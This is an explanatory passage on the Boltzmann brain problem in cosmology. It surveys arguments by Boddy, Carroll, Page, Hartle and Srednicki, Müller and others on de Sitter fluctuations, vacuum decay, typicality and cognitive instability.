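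Boddy and colleagues worked within the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which only the quantum state exists and every outcome of a measurement occurs on a separate branch of it. An event happens when the state splits into branches that no longer affect one another. This requires something out of equilibrium, such as a detector ready to record a result, and it raises the entropy. A fresh detector placed in de Sitter space would register thermal radiation for a while, then reach equilibrium and stop. An empty patch has no fresh detectors. On this view, the small probability e^(−ΔS) is the chance that someone who measured the vacuum would find a brain there, not a measure of how often brains appear.

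A universe like ours would have to reach this quiet state first. According to ordinary quantum field theory, the patch settles within a few times the present age of the universe, because disturbances cross the horizon and never come back. That is far too little time for a brain to form. This result holds only if the Hilbert space of possible states has infinitely many dimensions. In a finite one, the disturbances eventually return from the horizon, so recurrences and brains do occur.

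Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, acknowledge that their analysis does not change the 2002 paper's case of a closed patch with finitely many states. They avoid that case if there is another vacuum with exactly zero energy, because the full theory then has infinitely many states, even under complementarity. But their conclusion is also a problem for Albrecht and Sorbo, because if nothing fluctuates in the vacuum, inflation cannot restart from it.

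Lloyd objected that a stationary state can contain events. He used decoherent histories, a method that assigns probabilities to sequences of events that do not interfere with one another. His simplest example is an oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, in its state of lowest energy. Nothing happens if we describe the oscillator by its energy, but if we describe it by its phase, or position in its cycle, it moves steadily from one value to the next. Both descriptions meet the non-interference condition. Lloyd showed that thermal states have many such histories, including ones with random jumps, and he saw no reason why the thermal states of de Sitter space should be different.

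Boddy and colleagues had already answered an unpublished version of the oscillator example. They accepted the mathematics but argued that if an event happens whenever some allowed description includes it, the number of observers in the universe depends on which description a physicist picks. Carroll later added that by this standard brains would form even in empty space with no cosmological constant and zero temperature. Boddy and colleagues prefer a rule that uses the physics itself to separate large objects from their environment and counts only genuine branching, but they admit that nobody has worked this rule out.

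Carroll reports a different objection from Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel. They argue that a patch can look stationary on average even if things are happening on the separate branches, just as the average position of a crowd can stay fixed while people walk in all directions. Ruling this out requires knowing the state of everything outside the patch as well. Boddy and colleagues reply that we do know that state for the exact de Sitter vacuum, and that it contains no such branches. Carroll thinks a real universe is unlikely to end up in the kind of state Bennett and Riedel describe, but he considers both objections worth more study.

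The disagreement is partly about quantum mechanics itself. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) notes that even supporters of many-worlds, such as Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, disagree about whether anything happens in a stationary state. In Bohmian mechanics, where particles or fields always have definite configurations, each model gives a definite answer.

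### A universe that repeats exactly

In May 2026 Carroll and colleagues addressed the case that the stationary-vacuum argument does not cover. They accept a closed universe with finitely many states, unitary evolution and endless time, but drop the assumption of ergodicity.

Their idea is to choose the energy levels so that all the gaps between them are whole-number multiples of one small energy, ω. Every clock hand then completes a whole number of turns in the time

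T = 2π/ω

Each energy state of the universe has a phase that turns like a clock hand, at a rate set by its energy. If the energies are all multiples of a common unit, the hands return to their starting angles together after a fixed time, and the universe returns exactly to its starting state. The hands then repeat a single closed loop and miss almost all other combinations of angles, whereas with unrelated energies they would pass through nearly every combination before lining up again. If the loop begins at very low entropy, the universe can return to its big bang before many small fluctuations have had time to occur.

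Carroll and colleagues simulated a system with a 111-dimensional Hilbert space, which they divided into macrostates of 1, 10 and 100 dimensions. They chose random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 for the energy levels, in units of ω, and started the system in the one-dimensional macrostate, where the entropy is zero. The entropy rose quickly to just below its maximum and stayed there with small dips. Once per period it fell back to zero, far more often than the usual e^(−ΔS) rule predicts.

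In a universe of this kind, entropy rises in both directions from the minimum. A big bang seen from one side is the end of a collapse seen from the other, although observers on both sides would place the minimum in their past. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had warned that a special starting state would not help, because accidental worlds would eventually outnumber the one normal history, but in this universe the normal history returns before accidental worlds can outnumber it.

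For this to work, the period must be shorter than the wait for Boltzmann brains, which is about e^(10^66). Carroll and colleagues put the shortest plausible period at about 10^10 years. But a universe with an entropy of 10^122 has about e^(10^122) energy levels. If these were all separate and ω were as small as the typical gap between them, the period would be about e^(10^122), and brains would predominate again. Carroll and colleagues suggest that enormous numbers of levels may have exactly the same energy, which would keep ω large enough and point to symmetries in the underlying laws.

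Carroll and colleagues note that multiples of a small enough ω can approximate any finite set of energies as closely as one likes. This does not make the model much more natural, since a closer fit generally needs a smaller ω and so a longer period. The model also lacks a worked-out link between its quantum state and actual space, and it is unclear whether such a regular set of energies could produce a world in which objects interact only with their neighbours. They write that they "have no idea" why the energies should be multiples of one number or why the universe should start at such low entropy.

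## Page and Carroll on what our observations tell us

The replies so far dispute how many chance observers a universe with a cosmological constant would contain. That number matters only if we assume that our observations count against a theory that makes observations like ours rare among all observers. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind needed this assumption in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* but did not list it with their other three.

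### A variant of the Doomsday argument

In *Re: Nature Article*, a mailing-list post from the month the paper appeared, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2002) pointed out that the paper's reasoning has the same form as the Doomsday argument. That argument estimates how long humanity will last from our birth rank, which is our place in the order of all human births. About 10^11 people have been born so far. If there will be 2 × 10^11 in all, half of them have a rank as low as ours. If there will be 10^14, only one in a thousand does. Anyone who reasons as if drawn at random from all humans should therefore raise the odds of the smaller total against the larger by a factor of 500.

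| | Dyson, Kleban and Susskind | Doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose that | the universe has a true cosmological constant | humanity will not end soon |
| Then a tiny fraction of observers | see a universe like ours | have a birth rank like ours |
| Therefore | the universe has no true cosmological constant | humanity will end soon |

Wei Dai concluded that we should accept the first argument only if we think the second type of reasoning is sound. The first argument depends even more on the premise, because no evidence could outweigh its factor of exp(10^100), whereas ordinary evidence about humanity's prospects could outweigh the second's factor of 500.

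### Page's prediction of an early end

The physicist Don Page accepted the premise and the parallel, and drew a prediction from them in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006). He started from the fact that our observations are orderly. Far more disordered observations are possible, so a chance observer would hardly ever have one like ours. Ordinary observers need stars, which burn out, so a given region of the early universe leads to only a finite number of them. If space lasts for ever, the same region also leads to infinitely many chance observers, however rarely they form. Almost all observations would then be disordered, unlike ours, so Page concluded that space does not last for ever.

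It could end through bubbles, which form when a tiny region of the vacuum tunnels into a different state. Each bubble grows at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Let A be the expected number of new bubbles per unit of volume and time. Let H be the expansion rate once the cosmological constant dominates, so that distances grow as e^(Ht).

A place survives to time t only if no bubble began anywhere in the part of its past from which light could have reached it. In de Sitter space, each unit of time adds 4π/(3H³) to the spacetime volume of that past, so the chance of survival falls as e^(−4πAt/3H³). Meanwhile, the volume of space grows as e^(3Ht). The expected amount of surviving space shrinks only if the decay is faster than the growth:

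4πA/(3H³) > 3H, or A > (9/4π)H⁴.

If A is smaller, space grows faster than the bubbles destroy it, and the expected number of chance observers is infinite. This is true however rare they are, because any rate above zero gives an infinite number in an infinite volume.

The measurements available in 2006 put 1/H at about 16 billion years. The condition then requires about one new bubble every 18 billion years in a cube 18 billion light years across. Page calculated a half-life for our universe, the time until its chance of survival falls to half of today's value. It is less than 19 billion years for the slowest expansion that Page considered consistent with the data, and less than 15.7 billion for the central values. A bubble would arrive without warning, and at the minimum decay rate the risk that one destroys the Earth is about one in a billion per century.

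Page earlier considered a universe that ends everywhere at once, which could last about 10^60 years. Random decay gives a much stricter limit because some regions always escape it and keep growing.

### The weak points of the prediction

The decay rate has to fall in a narrow range. Page found that if it depends on the mass of the gravitino, a hypothetical particle, this mass must lie in a range only about 0.6 per cent wide. Physicists explain some such coincidences by noting that nobody would exist to observe the alternatives. That explains why the decay isn't much faster, since life needs time to develop, but not why it isn't slower. A slowly decaying universe has as many ordinary observers, along with infinitely many chance ones. If such universes exist elsewhere, their chance observers might outnumber us however fast our own space decays.

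Page (2009), in *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe*, suggested solving the problem by weighting each possible history of the universe by its number of observers per unit of spacetime volume instead of by their total number. In Planck units, a history that ends after 28 billion years has an observer density of about e^(−536). One that lasts almost for ever has a density of perhaps e^(−10^42), because nearly all of it is empty. Short histories then account for almost all observations, which would explain the narrow range. But Page remained sceptical, because quantum theory normally gives probabilities for the state of the universe at one time, not for whole histories.

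The prediction also depends on the measure, the rule for comparing numbers of observers when those numbers are infinite. Page counted the observers in a region that expands along with space. If inflation can restart in that region's distant future, it will produce infinitely many ordinary observers as well as infinitely many chance ones, and the ratio between them depends on where the count stops. Page proposed stopping the count before inflation restarts, but admitted this was ad hoc.

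Page's expanding region soon extends far beyond any one observer's horizon. Under the 2002 assumptions, the causal patch is the whole universe and its volume stays about the same, so the vacuum only has to decay before Boltzmann brains form. In *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, Freivogel and Lippert (2008) estimated that this limits the vacuum's lifetime to e^(10^40) Hubble times (a Hubble time is roughly the present age of the universe). They thought the exponent 40 could be wrong by 20 in either direction.

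They then examined a family of de Sitter vacua in string theory and found that none lasts longer than about e^(10^22) Hubble times. This limit is far below their central estimate but within their range. It depends on one way of constructing such vacua, and on the largest known value of a number that describes the shape of string theory's extra dimensions. If other vacua behave the same way, brains never come to predominate in a patch, and our universe need not end within 20 billion years.

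### Universes A and B

Carroll agreed with Page that we should reject theories in which most observers are chance fluctuations, but thought the usual reason was wrong. To explain this, he compared two imaginary universes, each about the size of our observable universe. Universe A lasts one Hubble time, or about 10^18 seconds. Universe B lasts a recurrence time, about e^(10^122) seconds.

Both universes start with the same kind of big bang, so they have the same number of ordinary observers. Carroll put this number between 10^11, the number of people who have ever lived, and 10^124, which allows for civilisations that simulate enormous numbers of minds. Brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66). In universe A, the volume and lifetime multiply this by only about 10^96, so the expected number of brains is practically zero. In universe B, it is about

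e^(10^122) × e^(−10^66) ≈ e^(10^122).

Nearly all observers in A are therefore ordinary and nearly all in B are brains, even though the estimate for ordinary observers is uncertain by 113 powers of ten.

By Bayes's theorem, a theory's probability after an observation is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before the observation) times its likelihood (the probability of the observation if the theory is true). In the standard argument, the observation is that we seem to be ordinary observers, and a theory's likelihood is the fraction of observers who would be ordinary if it were true. That fraction is about 1 in universe A and e^(−10^122) in universe B, so we can dismiss B if the two theories started out about equally plausible.

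However, some philosophers hold that a theory's prior probability should be proportional to the number of observers it contains, a rule called the self-indication assumption. If universe B has N_o ordinary observers and N_b brains, its prior times its likelihood is then proportional to

(N_o + N_b) × N_o/(N_o + N_b) = N_o.

Universe A gives the same result, so our observation no longer favours either universe. The rule cancels the Doomsday argument in the same way. Carroll rejects the rule because of an example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts a trillion times as many ordinary observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" who followed the rule would be almost certain that the theory with more observers was true before anyone had done an experiment.

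### Inhabitants of Jupiter

Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argued in *Are We Typical?* that the typicality premise is presumptuous too. Suppose one theory predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us, and another predicts none. It would be absurd to reject the first theory without looking at Jupiter, just because it makes humans unusual. In Carroll's numerical version, the typicality premise reduces an even chance that Jupiter has 10^12 inhabitants to less than 1 per cent.

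Hartle and Srednicki called this mistake the selection fallacy. We commit it when we reason as if some process had picked us at random from all intelligent beings, though no such process took place. They pointed out that both of them were human. If each were a separate random draw, the small probability of drawing a human would have to enter the calculation twice, and a paper with more authors would be stronger evidence against life on Jupiter. They proposed asking only how likely our data are to occur at least once under a given theory, and by that test universe B does as well as universe A.

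*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that this rule would put an end to experimental science. If enough laboratories exist in the universe, one of them will get even a very improbable result, so no result could count against a theory. Building a second laboratory would make an experiment less conclusive. The paper concedes that we have no direct evidence of being typical, but argues that science has succeeded by assuming that we are.

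*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) keeps typicality and uses the self-indication assumption to avoid the absurd conclusion about Jupiter. Under this assumption, the theory with more observers gains as much probability from their number as it loses by making us unusual. But the case against universe B also fails under this rule, so anyone who uses it to answer the Jupiter example gives up the standard argument against Boltzmann brains.

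Hartle and Srednicki later allowed assumptions about typicality, provided that physicists state them openly. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they combined each theory with a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability that we are any particular one of the observers the theory predicts. Experiments then test the theory and the distribution together. Universe B makes useful predictions if its distribution includes only observers who live soon after a big bang, but not if it treats all observers equally. If those predictions succeed, they support the assumption that we are not typical.

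### Using all our data

Carroll thought this last distribution was cheating, because it depends on whether the apparent evidence of a big bang is real, which no observer can check. He preferred a proposal by the statistician Radford Neal, in which you reason as if you were drawn at random from only those observers who have exactly the same knowledge, memories and perceptions as you. You know that you are human, so the number of beings on Jupiter makes no difference.

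But universe B remains a problem, because any region of it the size of ours probably contains only one ordinary observer with exactly your data and vast numbers of chance observers with the same data. Many of these chance observers have bodies, offices and telescopes that seem to show the microwave background. You could look through the telescope again, since radiation that appeared by chance should be gone a second later. But seeing it again would not settle whether you are a chance observer, because nearly all the observers who remember seeing it twice are chance observers too.

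Using all our data also changes the argument of the 2002 paper. Observers with warmer skies no longer count against the theory, because we consider only observers who see what we see. The objection becomes that, if the theory were true, nearly all of these observers would live in worlds that arose by chance, so we could not use our observations to learn about the past.

### Cognitive instability

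Carroll therefore gave a different reason for rejecting universe B. If physics and astronomy convince you that you live in it, you should conclude that you are probably a fluctuation. But then your memories of physics and astronomy came together by chance, so you can't trust them, and you have lost your reason for believing in universe B. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term from the philosopher David Albert, because it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. Since no evidence could settle whether it is true, Carroll recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

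That recommendation does not follow from the instability. Carroll accepts that we may live in universe B even if nobody can have good grounds for believing it, and nothing in the argument makes that improbable. Whether the vacuum decays is a question about physics, and the answer need not be one that lets us do science. Carroll defends the recommendation partly on practical grounds, saying it seems unreasonable to give much credence to the idea that we have no right to give credence to anything. This is a good reason to ignore universe B when deciding what to do. But Carroll also tells cosmologists to change or replace any model that leads to such a universe, and this treats a rule for reasoning as evidence about the vacuum. Carroll had criticised Hartle and Srednicki's distribution for favouring the answer we prefer, and the same criticism applies to a prior of zero.

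*Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) compares the problem of cognitive instability with a case of unreliable vision. Using a simple Bayesian model of each, it concludes that the threat of instability is an illusion.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose you have swallowed a pill that is equally likely to be harmless or to scramble your vision, and the label seems to say that it scrambles vision. If you believe the label, you shouldn't trust your eyes, but then you have no reason to believe the label. Now suppose that one harmless pill in 100 has this label by mistake, and that scrambled vision would show you those words one time in 1,000. The odds are then ten to one that the pill is harmless, and they don't shift again, because they already allow for the chance that your vision is scrambled. Scrambled vision becomes unlikely because it would rarely produce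 a readable label, even though you gave it a prior probability of one half.

Avni (2023), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, is more willing to accept the disturbing conclusion. Avni argues that it may be rational to believe your brain is probably extraterrestrial, and that cosmologists should not change their methods because of the puzzle.

### Page's Bayesian reply

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agreed with Carroll that such theories are cognitively unstable but thought that ordinary Bayesian reasoning was enough to reject them. Suppose there are N_O possible orderly observations and a much larger number, N_D, of disordered ones. In a universe with only ordinary observers, each orderly observation has a probability of 1/N_O. If brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers and have every possible observation equally often, the probability is only about 1/(N_O + N_D).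 A single orderly observation therefore favours the universe without brains by a factor of about

1 + N_D/N_O.

If a theory with Boltzmann brains predicted a million disordered observations for every orderly one, it would have to start out a million times more plausible than a theory without them for the two to end up equally plausible, given that our observations are orderly.

This argument doesn't require us to know that we are not brains. But it uses the premise that Hartle and Srednicki attacked, because it follows the same rule of taking the likelihood to be the share of all observations that are like ours. If Jupiter had inhabitants, human observations would be a smaller share of the total, so the rule would count against their existence before anyone looked. Hartle and Srednicki report that Page used the rule because typicality arises naturally in his own version of quantum theory,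 whose basic quantities represent conscious perceptions. Someone who does not accept that version needs another reason to use the rule.

### Induction instead of counting

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a model. Their paper, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, is mainly about machine learning, but an appendix applies its argument to cosmology. They start from a "no free lunch" theorem. If you consider every possible sequence of observations equally likely, you can learn nothing from experience, because every continuation remains equally likely whatever you have seen. You should then expect the order around you to dissolve at any moment, even if your universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

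Knowing the laws of physics does not help if you consider all states of the universe equally likely, since nearly all are close to equilibrium. Even with a gigabyte of reliable memory, you could never justify believing in more than about a gigabyte's worth of order. Everyone therefore needs a prior that favours some patterns over others. Ebtekar and colleagues favour patterns that a short computer program can generate. They cite earlier work by Hutter and by the physicist Markus Müller to argue that observers with this prior would consider themselves ordinary even if they knew that their universe was full of Boltzmann brains.

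They make a good case that trusting our memories requires an assumption in any universe, not just in one full of brains. Their conclusion about cosmological models is less secure. Under the prior, observers should expect the sky to look the same a moment from now. In universe B, most observers with our data would expect this and be wrong, and anyone who believed they lived in universe B would know that most such observers are wrong.

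Müller's own answer is that you are a pattern of information, which exists equally in an ordinary brain and in all its chance copies, rather than any particular one of those observers. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen challenges this view in a paper that the two wrote together as opponents, McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*. On Müller's view, it makes no sense to ask which observer you are, only what you will experience next. The most likely experiences are those that a short program could generate from your present pattern, which include ordinary life continuing but not dissolving into random radiation. The number of brains therefore does not affect what you should expect, and cosmologists cannot use it to rule out a model.

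McQueen objected that the pattern includes information you are not aware of. Müller had earlier used the example of an insect walking towards the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain traces of the edge, which make falling a likely next experience even if the insect doesn't notice them. A Boltzmann brain might contain similar traces of its surroundings, which would make dissolving likely. Müller replied that the surroundings of nearly all such brains are random and almost unrelated to the brain's state, so the pattern contains hardly any information about those surroundings.

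This answer requires giving up the idea that, at the most basic level, a physical world exists independently of observers. Someone watching a Boltzmann brain from outside would almost certainly see it dissolve, and Müller accepts that in such cases the chances for the brain and for the onlooker can differ. McQueen and Müller agree that more work is needed on what exactly the probabilities are probabilities of, and on how observers should make predictions when they can access only part of their own pattern.
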